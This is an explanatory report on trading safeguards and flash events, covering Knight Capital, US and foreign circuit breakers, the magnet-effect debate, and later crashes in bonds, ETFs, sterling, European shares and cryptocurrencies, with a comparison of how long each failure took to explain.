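Senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up when the market opened at 9:30, but noticing it did not help much. The position was in an account with a $2 million limit, which didn't stop any orders. The account combined positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which program was responsible. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and the program kept trading while staff looked for the fault. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those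 as well.

Knight had a better warning ten months earlier, in October 2011. It left test data in one of its systems after a weekend exercise, and the system used the data to quote prices when trading began on Monday, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Unlike the emails, the loss was impossible to overlook, and managers had the authority and time to look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. They restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a test-data check to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight "reacted to the events narrowly", fixing the exact problem without asking whether other systems could also send out mistaken orders. In August 2012 a different system sent out mistaken orders, and Knight still had no automatic way to stop it.

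## How do trading circuit breakers work, and how well?

A circuit breaker is a preset rule that pauses or limits trading when prices move past a threshold. On US stock markets, one rule halts all trading when the S&P 500 index falls 7, 13 or 20 percent in a day. Another keeps each share's price within a moving band, and a third makes brokers check orders before sending them to an exchange. Exchanges can now stop trading reliably, but it is much less clear that this calms a falling market. China dropped its first market-wide breaker after four trading days because the breaker had closed the market early on two of them.

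### Halting the whole market

On 19 October 1987, known as Black Monday, the Dow fell by more than 20 percent. Some of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which large investors followed computer models and sold more futures as prices fell. Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, led a presidential commission that investigated the crash and proposed circuit breakers. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the commission recognised that shares and the related futures would have to stop trading at the same time. If only one market stopped, people could keep selling in the other.

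American exchanges introduced the first halts in 1988. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the current rules permanent, traces how the thresholds changed:

| Approved | Fall that triggers a halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow down 250 or 400 points | 1 or 2 hours (30 or 60 minutes from 1996) |
| 1997 | Dow down 350 or 550 points | 30 or 60 minutes |
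| 1998 | Dow down 10, 20 or 30% | from 30 minutes to the rest of the day, depending on the size and time of the fall |
| 2012 | S&P 500 down 7, 13 or 20% | 15 minutes for the first two, the rest of the day for the third |

Thresholds set in points became outdated as share prices rose. A 250-point fall was 12 percent of the Dow in 1988 but only 4.5 percent by 1996. Even with higher thresholds in 1997, a fall of about 4.5 percent on 27 October set off the first halt ever, at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes prices had reached the second threshold, which ended trading for the day. The industry thought neither fall had justified a halt, so the SEC approved percentage thresholds instead and set the first at 10 percent.

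The market-wide halt did not trigger in the 2010 flash crash because the Dow fell about 9 percent, just short of the new threshold. Reaching the threshold would not have triggered a halt anyway, because it had stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., minutes before the crash.

The thresholds that the SEC approved in 2012 are still in force in 2026. Trading halts if the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., and a 20 percent fall at any time ends trading for the day. The index lost more than 7 percent during the flash crash, so today's rule would have halted trading.

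### When a share reaches its band

A market-wide halt does not protect a single share that collapses while the index holds steady. In June 2010, exchanges began pausing any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10 percent within five minutes. FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* notes that the pauses did not apply in the first 15 or last 25 minutes of the day. They also could not prevent the first bad trade, because a share had to trade at an extreme price before the pause began.

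The replacement, called limit up-limit down, blocks such trades in advance. An advisory committee to the CFTC and SEC supported it in 2011. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* explains that, unlike a simple pause, it lets trading continue if someone offers to trade at an acceptable price. The SEC approved limit up-limit down as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019.

The system calculates a reference price for each share, normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. Trades may not happen more than a set percentage above or below that price. For shares that closed above $3 the day before, the limit is 5 percent if they belong to the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, and 10 percent for most others. Cheaper shares have wider limits. The limits for the large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

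The LULD (limit up-limit down) Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) uses the example of a large company's share with a reference price of $25 and a price band from $23.75 to $26.25. If someone sends a very large sell order, it trades with every buyer down to $23.75, and the rest of the order waits there. The best remaining buyer offers $23.50, but a trade at that price would fall outside the band.

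The share is now in a "limit state", which can last up to 15 seconds. If buyers take everything on offer at $23.75, or the seller cancels, trading carries on. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause. The LULD Plan lets the exchange extend the pause by another five minutes.

This rule would have prevented the strangest trades of 2010, such as the sale of Accenture's $40 shares for a cent. A 5 percent band would at first have blocked any sale below about $38.

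But the band moves with the price, so it limits how fast a share can fall rather than how far. A share that fell steadily by 4 percent every five minutes would stay within 5 percent of its recent average, and so inside the band. After an hour it would have lost 39 percent.

In 2025 shares entered limit states 97,195 times, which led to 10,763 pauses, or about 43 per trading day. In roughly eight cases out of nine, the share left the limit state within 15 seconds, avoiding a pause. Most mini flash crashes are too small to trigger a limit state, since a move of 0.8 percent meets the usual definition and the narrowest band allows 5 percent. The committee saw no need to adjust the bands, but its members are the exchanges and FINRA, and the number of pauses does not show what would have happened without the pauses.

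The protection will be weaker at night, when fewer people trade and prices can move more easily. Some exchanges plan to trade shares for 23 hours a day, and the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The bands are generally 20 percent wide on each side. Reaching one does not automatically pause trading, so stopping a share will depend on the judgement of someone at the exchange that lists it. A halt lasts for the rest of the night. The exchanges expect to introduce these bands on 6 December 2026.

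### Checks at the broker

Both kinds of breaker respond to price moves, so a faulty program can lose a large sum across many shares without moving any one price far enough to cause a pause. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, therefore puts controls at the broker, which is closer to the source of the orders.

Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's name, without checking them. A broker must now have automatic checks that reject any order that would take the customer or the firm over a credit or capital limit. The checks must also reject orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and orders that look like accidental duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

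The rule does not explicitly require a kill switch. A broker could in principle comply by setting limits that reject each excessive order while a faulty program keeps running. Several exchanges later offered kill switches that cancel all of a firm's waiting orders and block new ones.

Knight Capital was already subject to the Market Access Rule when its trading program ran out of control in 2012, but its account limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. Such a limit can stop a failure before it reaches the market, but only if the firm installs it where it can block orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case it brought under the rule.

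Even well-designed checks might not have stopped the large sale in the flash crash. Waddell & Reed intended the sale, and its program split it into small orders that each looked normal. The sale was also in futures, which the SEC's rule does not cover. The advisory committee wanted the CFTC to introduce similar supervision for futures brokers, and wanted trading firms to show that they had considered how their algorithms would behave in very volatile markets.

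### Why a pause might help or backfire

One argument for pauses is that they give slower buyers time to act. A pension fund might be willing to buy a share that has just lost a tenth of its value, but someone has to notice the price, check for bad news and approve the purchase. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that a pause also gives brokers time to call their clients and collect more margin (money that investors must deposit against possible losses). A pause also lets staff find a faulty program and switch it off before it does more damage.

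How long a trading pause needs to be depends on its purpose. Five seconds was enough for trading programs to place new orders in the E-mini in 2010. Fifteen minutes gives a person time to make a simple decision, but Knight's staff needed about three times as long to stop their faulty program. Halting a market also doesn't repair a faulty program, which can start again when trading resumes if nobody has switched it off.

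The main argument against circuit breakers is that as the market nears the threshold, traders who expect a halt may sell sooner to avoid getting stuck, which makes the halt more likely. This is called the "magnet effect". *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how it can arise even if nobody panics.

An earlier version of the paper, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), describes the model in detail. The model has two kinds of investor, optimists and pessimists, who disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. Optimists borrow money to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can sell as the price falls and repay their debts. If it closes, they can't sell and a further fall could ruin them, so they refuse to hold shares bought with borrowed money when trading stops.

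Suppose optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $90, and optimists have 90 percent of the wealth. While the market is open, the price is about $99, the average of the two valuations weighted by wealth. When the market is about to close, the optimists must sell the shares they bought with borrowed money. Only pessimists can buy them, so the price must fall to the $90 they will pay.

If the pessimists had half the wealth, the price would start at about $95 and fall by only $5. The breaker therefore causes the biggest extra fall when pessimists are rare, which Chen and his co-authors found surprising. Investors also foresee the problem, so optimists start selling before the price reaches the threshold. This lowers the price and makes it more volatile, which makes a halt more likely.

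The model leaves out the main reasons for having a breaker, since it contains no slow buyers and no faulty programs. Its market also stays closed until the end of the period, which is more like the American closure after a 20 percent fall than a 15-minute halt. An investor who can sell again in 15 minutes has less reason to rush. The model does include one benefit, since closing the market makes very large price swings within a day less likely. But it mainly demonstrates that a breaker has drawbacks even in a market that works well.

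### Is there a magnet effect?

The researchers looked for the effect in E-mini trading records from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey summarises the results in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market got closer to a halt, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased. Volatility rose most steeply near the threshold.

This is what the model predicts, but a market close to a 7 percent threshold has already fallen sharply, and such days are volatile with or without a breaker. The S&P 500 also fell by 6 percent or more on only five days between the introduction of limit up-limit down and the official review of the March 2020 halts, all in the same two weeks.

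Studies of price limits on single shares and futures draw on more data, but their results conflict. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) found no consensus in earlier research. One study of American bond futures found that prices tended to reverse near the limit, while another found a magnet effect in Korean shares. Results from one market evidently do not apply to all others.

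Market-wide halts and limits on single shares may also interact. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that reached their upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards those limits was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of a market-wide halt. But this result comes from a small group of shares.

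The magnet effect might depend on what triggers the halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that, in its model, the effect is weaker when trading stops at a certain level of volatility rather than a certain price. Hui Chen, who co-wrote the earlier model, similarly recommends that regulators look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. A trigger based on a fixed percentage fall in price is easier to understand, but it cannot distinguish a broken market from one reacting to bad news.

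### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock markets. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall would close the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the market reached both thresholds. Trading halted for 15 minutes at the first, and the market fell to the second seven minutes after trading resumed. The market reached both thresholds again on 7 January, and the trading day lasted half an hour, including the halt. Regulators suspended the rule that day.

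The design made waiting especially risky because, after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would end trading until the next day. Anyone who needed to sell had to do it immediately. In the American system, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the market can reopen after both. But the thresholds that ended trading early in New York in October 1997 were less than three points apart, and prices fell from the first to the second soon after trading resumed.

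Chen thinks the Chinese thresholds were too tight for a market where prices move so much on ordinary days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed its adjustment to new prices and contributed to volatility. The case for a magnet effect is stronger in China than anywhere else, but two days can't show how far prices would have fallen without a breaker. Investors already had reasons to sell, including worries about the economy and the currency.

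### March 2020

The American thresholds introduced after the flash crash were first triggered at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The S&P 500 fell 7 percent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. On 16 March the halt began one second after the market opened.

The halt mechanism worked well. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Some trading continued in other markets after the halts began. Exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades made during the halts, and about 4,400 futures and related options were traded in the first minute of a halt.

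The index fell further after each halt, by between one and five percentage points. On 16 March it fell as much as 12.18 percent, close to the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers studied the four days, and the New York Stock Exchange concluded from the group's report that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm.

The SEC agreed about the lack of harm but called the evidence for a calming effect inconclusive. Three of the halts came at the start of the day, so there was little earlier trading to compare with. Prices became less volatile afterwards, but they usually do after the first part of the day. Some shares became more volatile after a halt, though the SEC did not think this proved the halt was the cause.

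The working group also concluded that the thresholds had not caused a magnet effect, because the index settled at levels unrelated to them. That doesn't show whether people sold faster as the index approached the 7 percent threshold, which is the main question. Of the five days when the index fell at least 6 percent, four reached the threshold and one, 11 March, stopped at 6.07 percent, but as many might have reached it without a magnet effect.

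Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022) reports a more favourable study of the same four halts by the World Federation of Exchanges, which found that returns stabilised on average. The federation represents the exchanges that operate these breakers. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the threshold, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

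### Pauses in single shares and contracts

Single-share pauses happen far more often than market-wide halts, but their effects are still hard to measure. A pause follows an extreme price move, and trading tends to calm down after such moves even without a pause. Researchers therefore have to compare paused shares with shares that moved just as much but kept trading.

Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin made this comparison for the New York Stock Exchange in a 1994 study. On the first full day after a halt, prices were 50 to 115 percent more volatile than after similar moves without one. Officials called those halts by hand, often because of company news, so the result may not apply to today's automatic pauses, but it does show that markets are not always calmer after a pause.

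Automatic pauses can also delay the market's response to real news. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied halts that began immediately after economic data was released. In the E-mini, prices took longer to reach a new level after such a halt and tended to overshoot it, according to a summary by Winkelmann (2025). He suggests that traders treat the halt itself as additional news. The market was working properly in these cases, so stopping it only delayed a price change that was going to happen.

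Circuit breakers are better suited to handling mistaken orders. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which such orders pushed the price down and set off stop-loss selling. Trading pauses and price limits worked about equally well when they had the same width and time window. The result might differ if prices fell because the company was worth less, or if the breaker applied only to an index.

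### South Korea's ten halts in 2026

South Korea has recently used its market-wide breaker more often than any of these countries. Trading in Seoul stops for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, its main share index, falls at least 8 percent and stays down that much for a minute. Further thresholds are at 15 and 20 percent, according to UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026). During the halt, investors can cancel orders but can't place new ones, and a ten-minute auction follows before normal trading resumes.

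The exchange also has a "sidecar", which suspends orders from trading programs for five minutes when index futures move sharply. On 7 July 2026 it stopped program selling at 10:23 a.m., but the index kept falling and reached the 8 percent threshold for a trading halt at 1:51 p.m. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) counts this as the sixth halt of the year and the twelfth in the exchange's history. The tenth halt of the year came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts KOSPI stock trading for 20 minutes*.

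After the halt on 15 October, the KOSPI closed 7.57 percent down, slightly above the level that had triggered the halt. The pause may have helped prevent a deeper fall that day. But from the close on 6 July to the close on 15 October, a period with four halts, the index lost about 31 percent. The Korea Times' *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes* (2026) reports that investors were selling technology shares partly because they doubted that the boom in artificial intelligence would last. A halt could delay their sales by 20 minutes, but it couldn't resolve those doubts.

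## Why did flash events continue after the 2010 reforms?

The reforms that followed the 2010 flash crash mainly covered American shares, and most later flash events happened in other markets: US government bonds in 2014, the pound in 2016, European shares in 2022 and cryptocurrencies in 2025. The exception came on 24 August 2015, when American shares and funds plunged at the opening of trading. The new trading pauses worked as designed that morning but probably slowed the recovery.

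### Government bonds in 2014

The price bands and pauses for shares do not apply to Treasuries, the bonds of the US government. These bonds trade on electronic platforms and through dealers, while futures on them trade at CME. According to the *Joint Staff Report* (2015) by staff of the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other agencies, the futures had circuit breakers for very rapid price moves, but the bond platforms had none.

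A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at the current price, so it falls when the price rises. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year Treasury fell from 2.02 percent at 9:33 a.m. to 1.86 percent six minutes later, and was back at 1.99 percent by 9:45. The fall of 16 basis points (0.16 percentage points) means that the price rose by roughly 1.4 percent, which is ordinary for a share but was extraordinary for a Treasury without any news. Over the day, the yield moved within a range of 37 basis points. Only three days since 1998 had seen a wider range, each after a major policy announcement.

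The only notable news that morning was a slightly weak retail sales report at 8:30. A surprise of that size would normally lower the yield by about 2 basis points, but the yield fell by 11 in the next 25 minutes. The sharpest move came more than half an hour after that.

No safeguard halted trading in bonds or futures during the move. As in 2010, volume was high and liquidity was low. Trading reached six to ten times its usual level, while the orders waiting for the ten-year bond shrank to about a fifth of their average for that time of day. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices and for a while offered almost nothing for sale. Fast trading firms kept that gap narrow but offered smaller amounts.

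The agencies' staff found no single cause. No group of traders changed its holdings much during those twelve minutes, and no large order directly explained the move. Without an order comparable to Waddell & Reed's sale in 2010, a check on oversized orders would not have prevented it.

CME added price limits to some of its interest-rate futures that December, but the bond platforms still had no circuit breakers the following July. Bond and futures prices follow each other within about five milliseconds, so halting only the futures would leave bond traders without a price they normally rely on.

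### The pauses of 24 August 2015

*US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), a paper by the fund company BlackRock, calls August 24, 2015, the first true opportunity to assess the reforms. Shares had fallen overnight in Asia. Before the American share market opened, the E-mini reached its 5 percent limit, and CME paused trading in it from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. Then a flood of sell orders arrived, many of them apparently stop orders from ordinary investors. SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 percent by 9:35. By 9:40 it had risen back above its opening price.

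The market-wide halt should start when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, but it did not start that morning. The SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility* explains why, according to a summary reprinted by Hedge Fund Alpha, an investment news site. The index uses each share's latest price on its home exchange. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the others, so it showed a fall of only 5.2 percent, although the shares that SPY held had lost 8 percent at live prices. With current prices, the halt would probably have started. As at Natanz, an automatic safeguard relied on a false reading, though here nobody had falsified it.

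The pauses for individual securities did start. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), the New York Stock Exchange's own review, counts 1,278 of them, compared with 39 on a typical day. Of these, 1,061 were in exchange-traded products, most of which are ETFs. The pauses were concentrated in relatively few products. On NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most ETFs, about four-fifths of the products had none, while 79 had at least five.

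### How halts separated funds from their holdings

Arbitrage normally keeps an ETF's price close to the value of the shares it holds. If the fund trades at $96 and its holdings are worth $100, a market maker can buy the fund, sell the shares and keep the difference. But the market maker needs to know what the shares are worth, be able to sell them and trust that neither trade will be canceled.

On 24 August many of the shares had not opened or were paused, so nobody had a current price for them. Market makers can often protect themselves by selling index futures instead, but the main futures were at their price limits when the share market opened. A rule that restricts short selling (selling borrowed shares) in falling markets also took effect for more than 2,000 securities.

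Other safeguards caused market makers to stop trading. Some told the exchange that they had reached the risk limits required by the Market Access Rule and could not send more orders until someone overrode the limits. Programs built to exploit price gaps of a few hundredths of a percent may have treated much larger gaps as data errors and shut down. Some market makers also feared that the index would reach the 7 percent threshold and leave them unable to sell what they had bought.

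Market makers also worried, as they had in 2010, that exchanges would cancel trades. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a firm that buys 100 shares of a fund at $96 and sells them at $96.10, for a profit of $10. If an exchange cancels the purchase after the price has recovered to $103, the firm has to buy the shares again and loses $690. Market makers could not know at 9:35 that the exchanges would cancel very few trades.

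With fewer market makers, sell orders pushed many funds down to their lower price bands, and trading in them paused. Traders could no longer use a paused fund to price or hedge related funds and shares. Each pause therefore made other securities harder to trade, and those securities could then reach their own bands.

The rules also made it easier for prices to fall than to recover. Bands were twice as wide until 9:45 as afterwards, so a large fund could fall 10 percent before reaching its lower band but later rise only 5 percent before reaching its upper one. A fund that had dropped to $80 while its holdings were worth $96 would pause at $84, $88.20 and $92.61 on the way up if it reopened each time at the price where it had stopped. Those three five-minute pauses would keep the price too low for at least 15 minutes, even if every trader agreed that the fund was worth $96.

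This seems to have happened often. More than 60 percent of the pauses came when prices were rising, and 88 percent of those came after the bands narrowed. NYSE Arca also limited how far a fund's price could move in the auction that ended a pause. A fund could therefore reopen well below the value of its holdings, jump to the upper band and pause again.

Halts were only part of the cause, however. QQQ, a fund that holds only Nasdaq-listed shares, traded far below the value of its holdings until 9:37, although all of those shares had opened at exactly 9:30. The New York exchange cites this as evidence that its own slow openings were at most a secondary factor. It had an interest in that conclusion, but the example does show that a gap between a fund's price and the value of its holdings could appear without delayed openings. A shortage of buyers probably caused most of the gaps, and the halts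 then kept many of them from closing.

### Repairing the pause rules

In 2016, the SEC approved a change to how exchanges set a security's first price band of the day when it had no opening trade. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses* explains that exchanges would now base the band on the previous day's closing price. They had previously used the midpoint between the opening bid and ask, which could be far from a sensible price in a rarely traded fund. Wilson and colleagues report an analysis finding that the change could eliminate 80 to 90 percent of spurious pauses.

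A larger change was to the rules for reopening trading. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twelfth Amendment* (2016) describes the old rule, under which any exchange could resume trading if the listing exchange had not reopened a share within ten minutes. Trading could also run briefly without price bands after it restarted. On 24 August, more than 4,000 trades took place outside the bands just after an opening or reopening.

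The new rule, approved in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), keeps a pause in place until the listing exchange reopens trading in the share, unless that exchange has a technical failure. No exchange may resume trading without price bands. The listing exchanges also agreed on a common procedure for extending a pause when they cannot find a price that balances buyers and sellers. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the ICI, a trade body for investment funds, had called for this kind of coordination.

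Longer pauses in a share's trading make any fund that holds it harder to price. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged this but expected more reliable reopening prices to compensate. The amendment also left the rules on cancelled trades inconsistent with the price bands, as noted in one of the two public comments on it. It therefore did not remove one of the risks that had kept market makers away.

### The pound in 2016

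Currency trading has no central exchange. Banks and other firms trade with one another directly or on many separate platforms, and no rule can halt all of this trading. CME, a futures exchange, applies automatic pauses and price limits to its sterling futures, but it handles only about 5 to 10 percent of sterling trading.

The most detailed account of the 2016 crash is *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. According to the report, heavy selling began just after midnight in London and pushed the pound from $1.26 to $1.2494 in eight seconds. The gap between bid and ask hardly changed at first, so the market was still working.

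At 00:07:15, CME's system paused trading in the futures for ten seconds. The pound was then at about $1.24 in the spot market, where traders exchange the currencies themselves. Spreads there widened sharply at the same moment, and 26 seconds later the pound traded at $1.1491 on one of the main platforms. About four-fifths of the fall came after the pause began. In *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018) report that the pound fell nearly 10 percent in around 40 seconds and recovered most of the loss within ten minutes.

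In 2010 the E-mini began to recover after a similar pause on the same exchange, CME. That pause stopped the whole market in the contract, whereas the pause in sterling futures left most sterling trading open. The BIS thinks some firms relied on data from both the futures exchange and the main spot platform, and withdrew when trading stopped on the first and buyers ran out on the second. The pause may therefore have made the crash worse, but the BIS says it cannot separate the pause's effect on the spot market from that of the large price moves that triggered it.

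CME's other safeguard, a daily limit on how far the futures could fall, also failed to stop the pound's fall. The futures reached that limit fourteen seconds after the pause began. For the next two minutes they could not trade below it, but the spot price fell further. CME then halted the futures for another two minutes.

The BIS lists several likely contributors to the crash, including stop orders and banks that sold pounds to protect themselves against losses on options. It also notes that the staff on duty in Asia had less experience trading sterling and choosing algorithms to suit the conditions. Data from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, showed that banks and other dealers amplified the fall by leaving the market. But the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, published more than a year later, still did not explain precisely how it began.

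### A $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm meant to sell $58 million of shares. According to the FCA, the trader entered the order incorrectly and created a basket worth $444 billion.

Citigroup had automatic checks like those the American Market Access Rule requires of brokers. They blocked $255 billion of the basket but let the other $189 billion, still more than 3,000 times the intended amount, through to a selling algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Several national share indexes dropped suddenly and rebounded. Sweden's was down about 8 percent at its lowest point.

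Pop-up alerts warned the trader about the size of the order. Better Regulation, a legal information service, reports that poor design allowed the trader to override them. Knight Capital's staff had generally not read the emails about their faulty program. These alerts reached the right person before any shares were sold, but they failed because they left the decision to the person who had just made the mistake. A limit that rejected the whole basket and that the trader could not override would have prevented the sale.

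The algorithm's slow pace did more to limit the damage. It was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, so it had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled the order. A program that sold as fast as it could find buyers would have left much less time to notice the mistake.

Two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million for failures in its systems between April 2018 and May 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed £27.8 million of this, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, imposed the rest. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) lists, among other breaches, a breach of the rule that firms must have effective risk controls for algorithmic trading. Britain therefore already required these controls, but Citigroup's did not work well enough.

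### Cryptocurrencies in 2025

Many cryptocurrency exchanges let customers bet with borrowed money. If a customer's deposit no longer covers the losses, the exchange's software closes the bet automatically. When prices are falling, the software sells, which can set off further forced sales, as stop orders did in the E-mini in 2010.

On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, exchanges closed an estimated $19 billion of such bets within a day. This figure includes borrowed money, so customers' own losses were smaller. The exchanges operate around the clock in many countries, and no shared circuit breaker covers them. Arbitrage also failed in places. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while staying close to a dollar elsewhere.

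### When one market stops and another stays open

Pausing one market can harm another if people who still want to sell go there instead, as they did in 2010 when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in individual stocks. When South Korea suspended program selling on 7 July 2026, other investors could likewise still sell.

A pause can also deprive traders elsewhere of a price they need, so they stop buying. The evidence for this is better in the later events. Market makers described it in interviews after August 2015, and the BIS found signs of it in the sterling crash. By contrast, nobody has shown that traders who could not sell sterling futures sold pounds in the spot market instead.

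Neither effect explains how these events began. In 2014, trading in the bonds and futures continued without a pause, and their prices moved together. The pound was falling quickly before CME paused trading in pound futures, and Citigroup's order came from a typing error. Gaps between safeguards mainly help explain why the sudden moves went so far.

Closing related markets together, as a market-wide halt does for American shares and index futures, would remove some of these gaps, but no single regulator could order this for currencies and cryptocurrencies because they trade in many countries. Designers of safeguards also have to anticipate the kind of failure that will occur. Wilson and colleagues say that the price bands had largely worked when a single share moved sharply, but nobody had tested them in a market-wide fall before August 2015.

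### Does it matter if prices recover?

One reply is that flash events are too brief to do serious harm. In *Market Functioning*, Salmon (2017), the Bank of England's head of markets, remarked that the sterling crash took less time than buying his morning latte. The BIS found that the crash hardly affected other currencies or markets and that no institution important to the whole financial system suffered material losses. The BIS also suggested that traders may have learned from earlier events. Even in August 2015, during a worldwide fall in share prices, SPY recovered most of its sudden loss within minutes.

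This is good evidence that the financial system can survive a few minutes of badly wrong prices. But flash events reverse partly by definition, because a sudden fall that does not reverse is called a crash. A list of flash events therefore leaves out the cases that would count most against the reply.

A price recovery also does not help everyone. An investor whose stop order sold a fund at its lowest price on 24 August did not get the fund back when the price rose. Cryptocurrency customers whose bets were closed automatically did not get them back either. The pound itself at first recovered only to about 2.2 percent below its earlier level.

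Prices recover only if someone with money is confident that they are wrong. It was easier to be confident in 2014 and 2016, when little had happened to change the value of a Treasury or a pound. During a banking crisis, buyers might not know whether a sudden fall was a malfunction or a response to bad news, and might wait. The agencies that studied the Treasury market also raised the possibility that electronic trading improves liquidity on most days but occasionally causes severe disruptions. If so, years of calm trading would be weak evidence of how well the market would function during a disruption.

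## How long did it take to explain each failure?

Researchers published an analysis of Slammer within about a week of the outbreak, but regulators took 147 days to explain the 2010 flash crash and 271 days to report on a twelve-minute move in the Treasury market. Worms were easier to explain because anyone with an infected machine had a copy of the program. Investigators of a trading crash had to collect confidential records from many firms and exchanges and work out the order of events. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, to speed up this work, but they did not finish it until 2024.

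### Minutes of failure, months of analysis

Reconstruction time is the time from a failure to the first authoritative account of it. Dividing it by the length of the failure gives how many times the failure could have run before anyone explained it.

| Failure | Length | First full account | Reconstruction time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | 49 hours | Spafford's analysis, the same month | at most 4 weeks | at most 14 |
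| Slammer, 2003 | 10 minutes | Moore and colleagues' analysis, the same month | about a week at most | about 1,000 at most |
| Flash crash, 2010 | 36 minutes | CFTC and SEC staff report, 30 September 2010 | 147 days | 5,900 |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | SEC order, 16 October 2013 | 441 days | 14,100 |
| Treasury market, 2014 | 12 minutes | Joint Staff Report, 13 July 2015 | 271 days | 32,500 |
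| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | 31 months | Langner's findings, 15 November 2010 | 36 months | 1.2 |

These ratios are rough because they depend on what one counts. The 36 minutes for the flash crash run from the start of Waddell & Reed's sale to the near-complete recovery of the E-mini. Counting only the steepest four and a half minutes raises the ratio to about 47,000. If we keep the full 36 minutes but treat the preliminary report as the first account, the ratio is 480, because the regulators' staff released that report twelve days after the crash (CFTC, 2010).

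The ratio also depends heavily on how short the failure was. Slammer's ratio is much higher than the Morris worm's, although the analysis of Slammer probably came sooner. Stuxnet's is close to one because the worm had circulated for at least 31 months before anyone identified it. Langner's team then took another 151 days to publish its finding about the recorded sensor data, about as long as regulators spent on the flash crash.

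Knight Capital blamed newly installed trading software the day after its failure. The firm had both the faulty program and the records of what the program had done. The public had to wait 441 days for the details, until the SEC had investigated and agreed a settlement.

### Why worms were easier to explain

The main evidence about a worm is its code, and every infected machine receives a copy. Teams at MIT and Berkeley finished translating the Morris worm into readable code within two days of its release, without needing permission from its author or any other site. Moore, Paxson and colleagues announced the results of *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* on a mailing list for network operators and put the full analysis on three public websites, so others could check it against their own copies of the worm.

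Researchers could tell from Slammer's code how it spread but not who wrote it, and they could not tell from Stuxnet's code how many centrifuges it had broken. Stuxnet took longer to understand because it attacked industrial equipment that few antivirus researchers knew well.

A trading crash results from the orders of thousands of traders, whose programs are trade secrets, so investigators have no single program to take apart. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010) describes a preliminary report of 151 pages, based on trades in more than 19 billion shares and the best bid and ask on each exchange, for over 7,800 securities, in every millisecond of the day. The article still calls the report "not very illuminating", and investigators could not say what had caused the crash.

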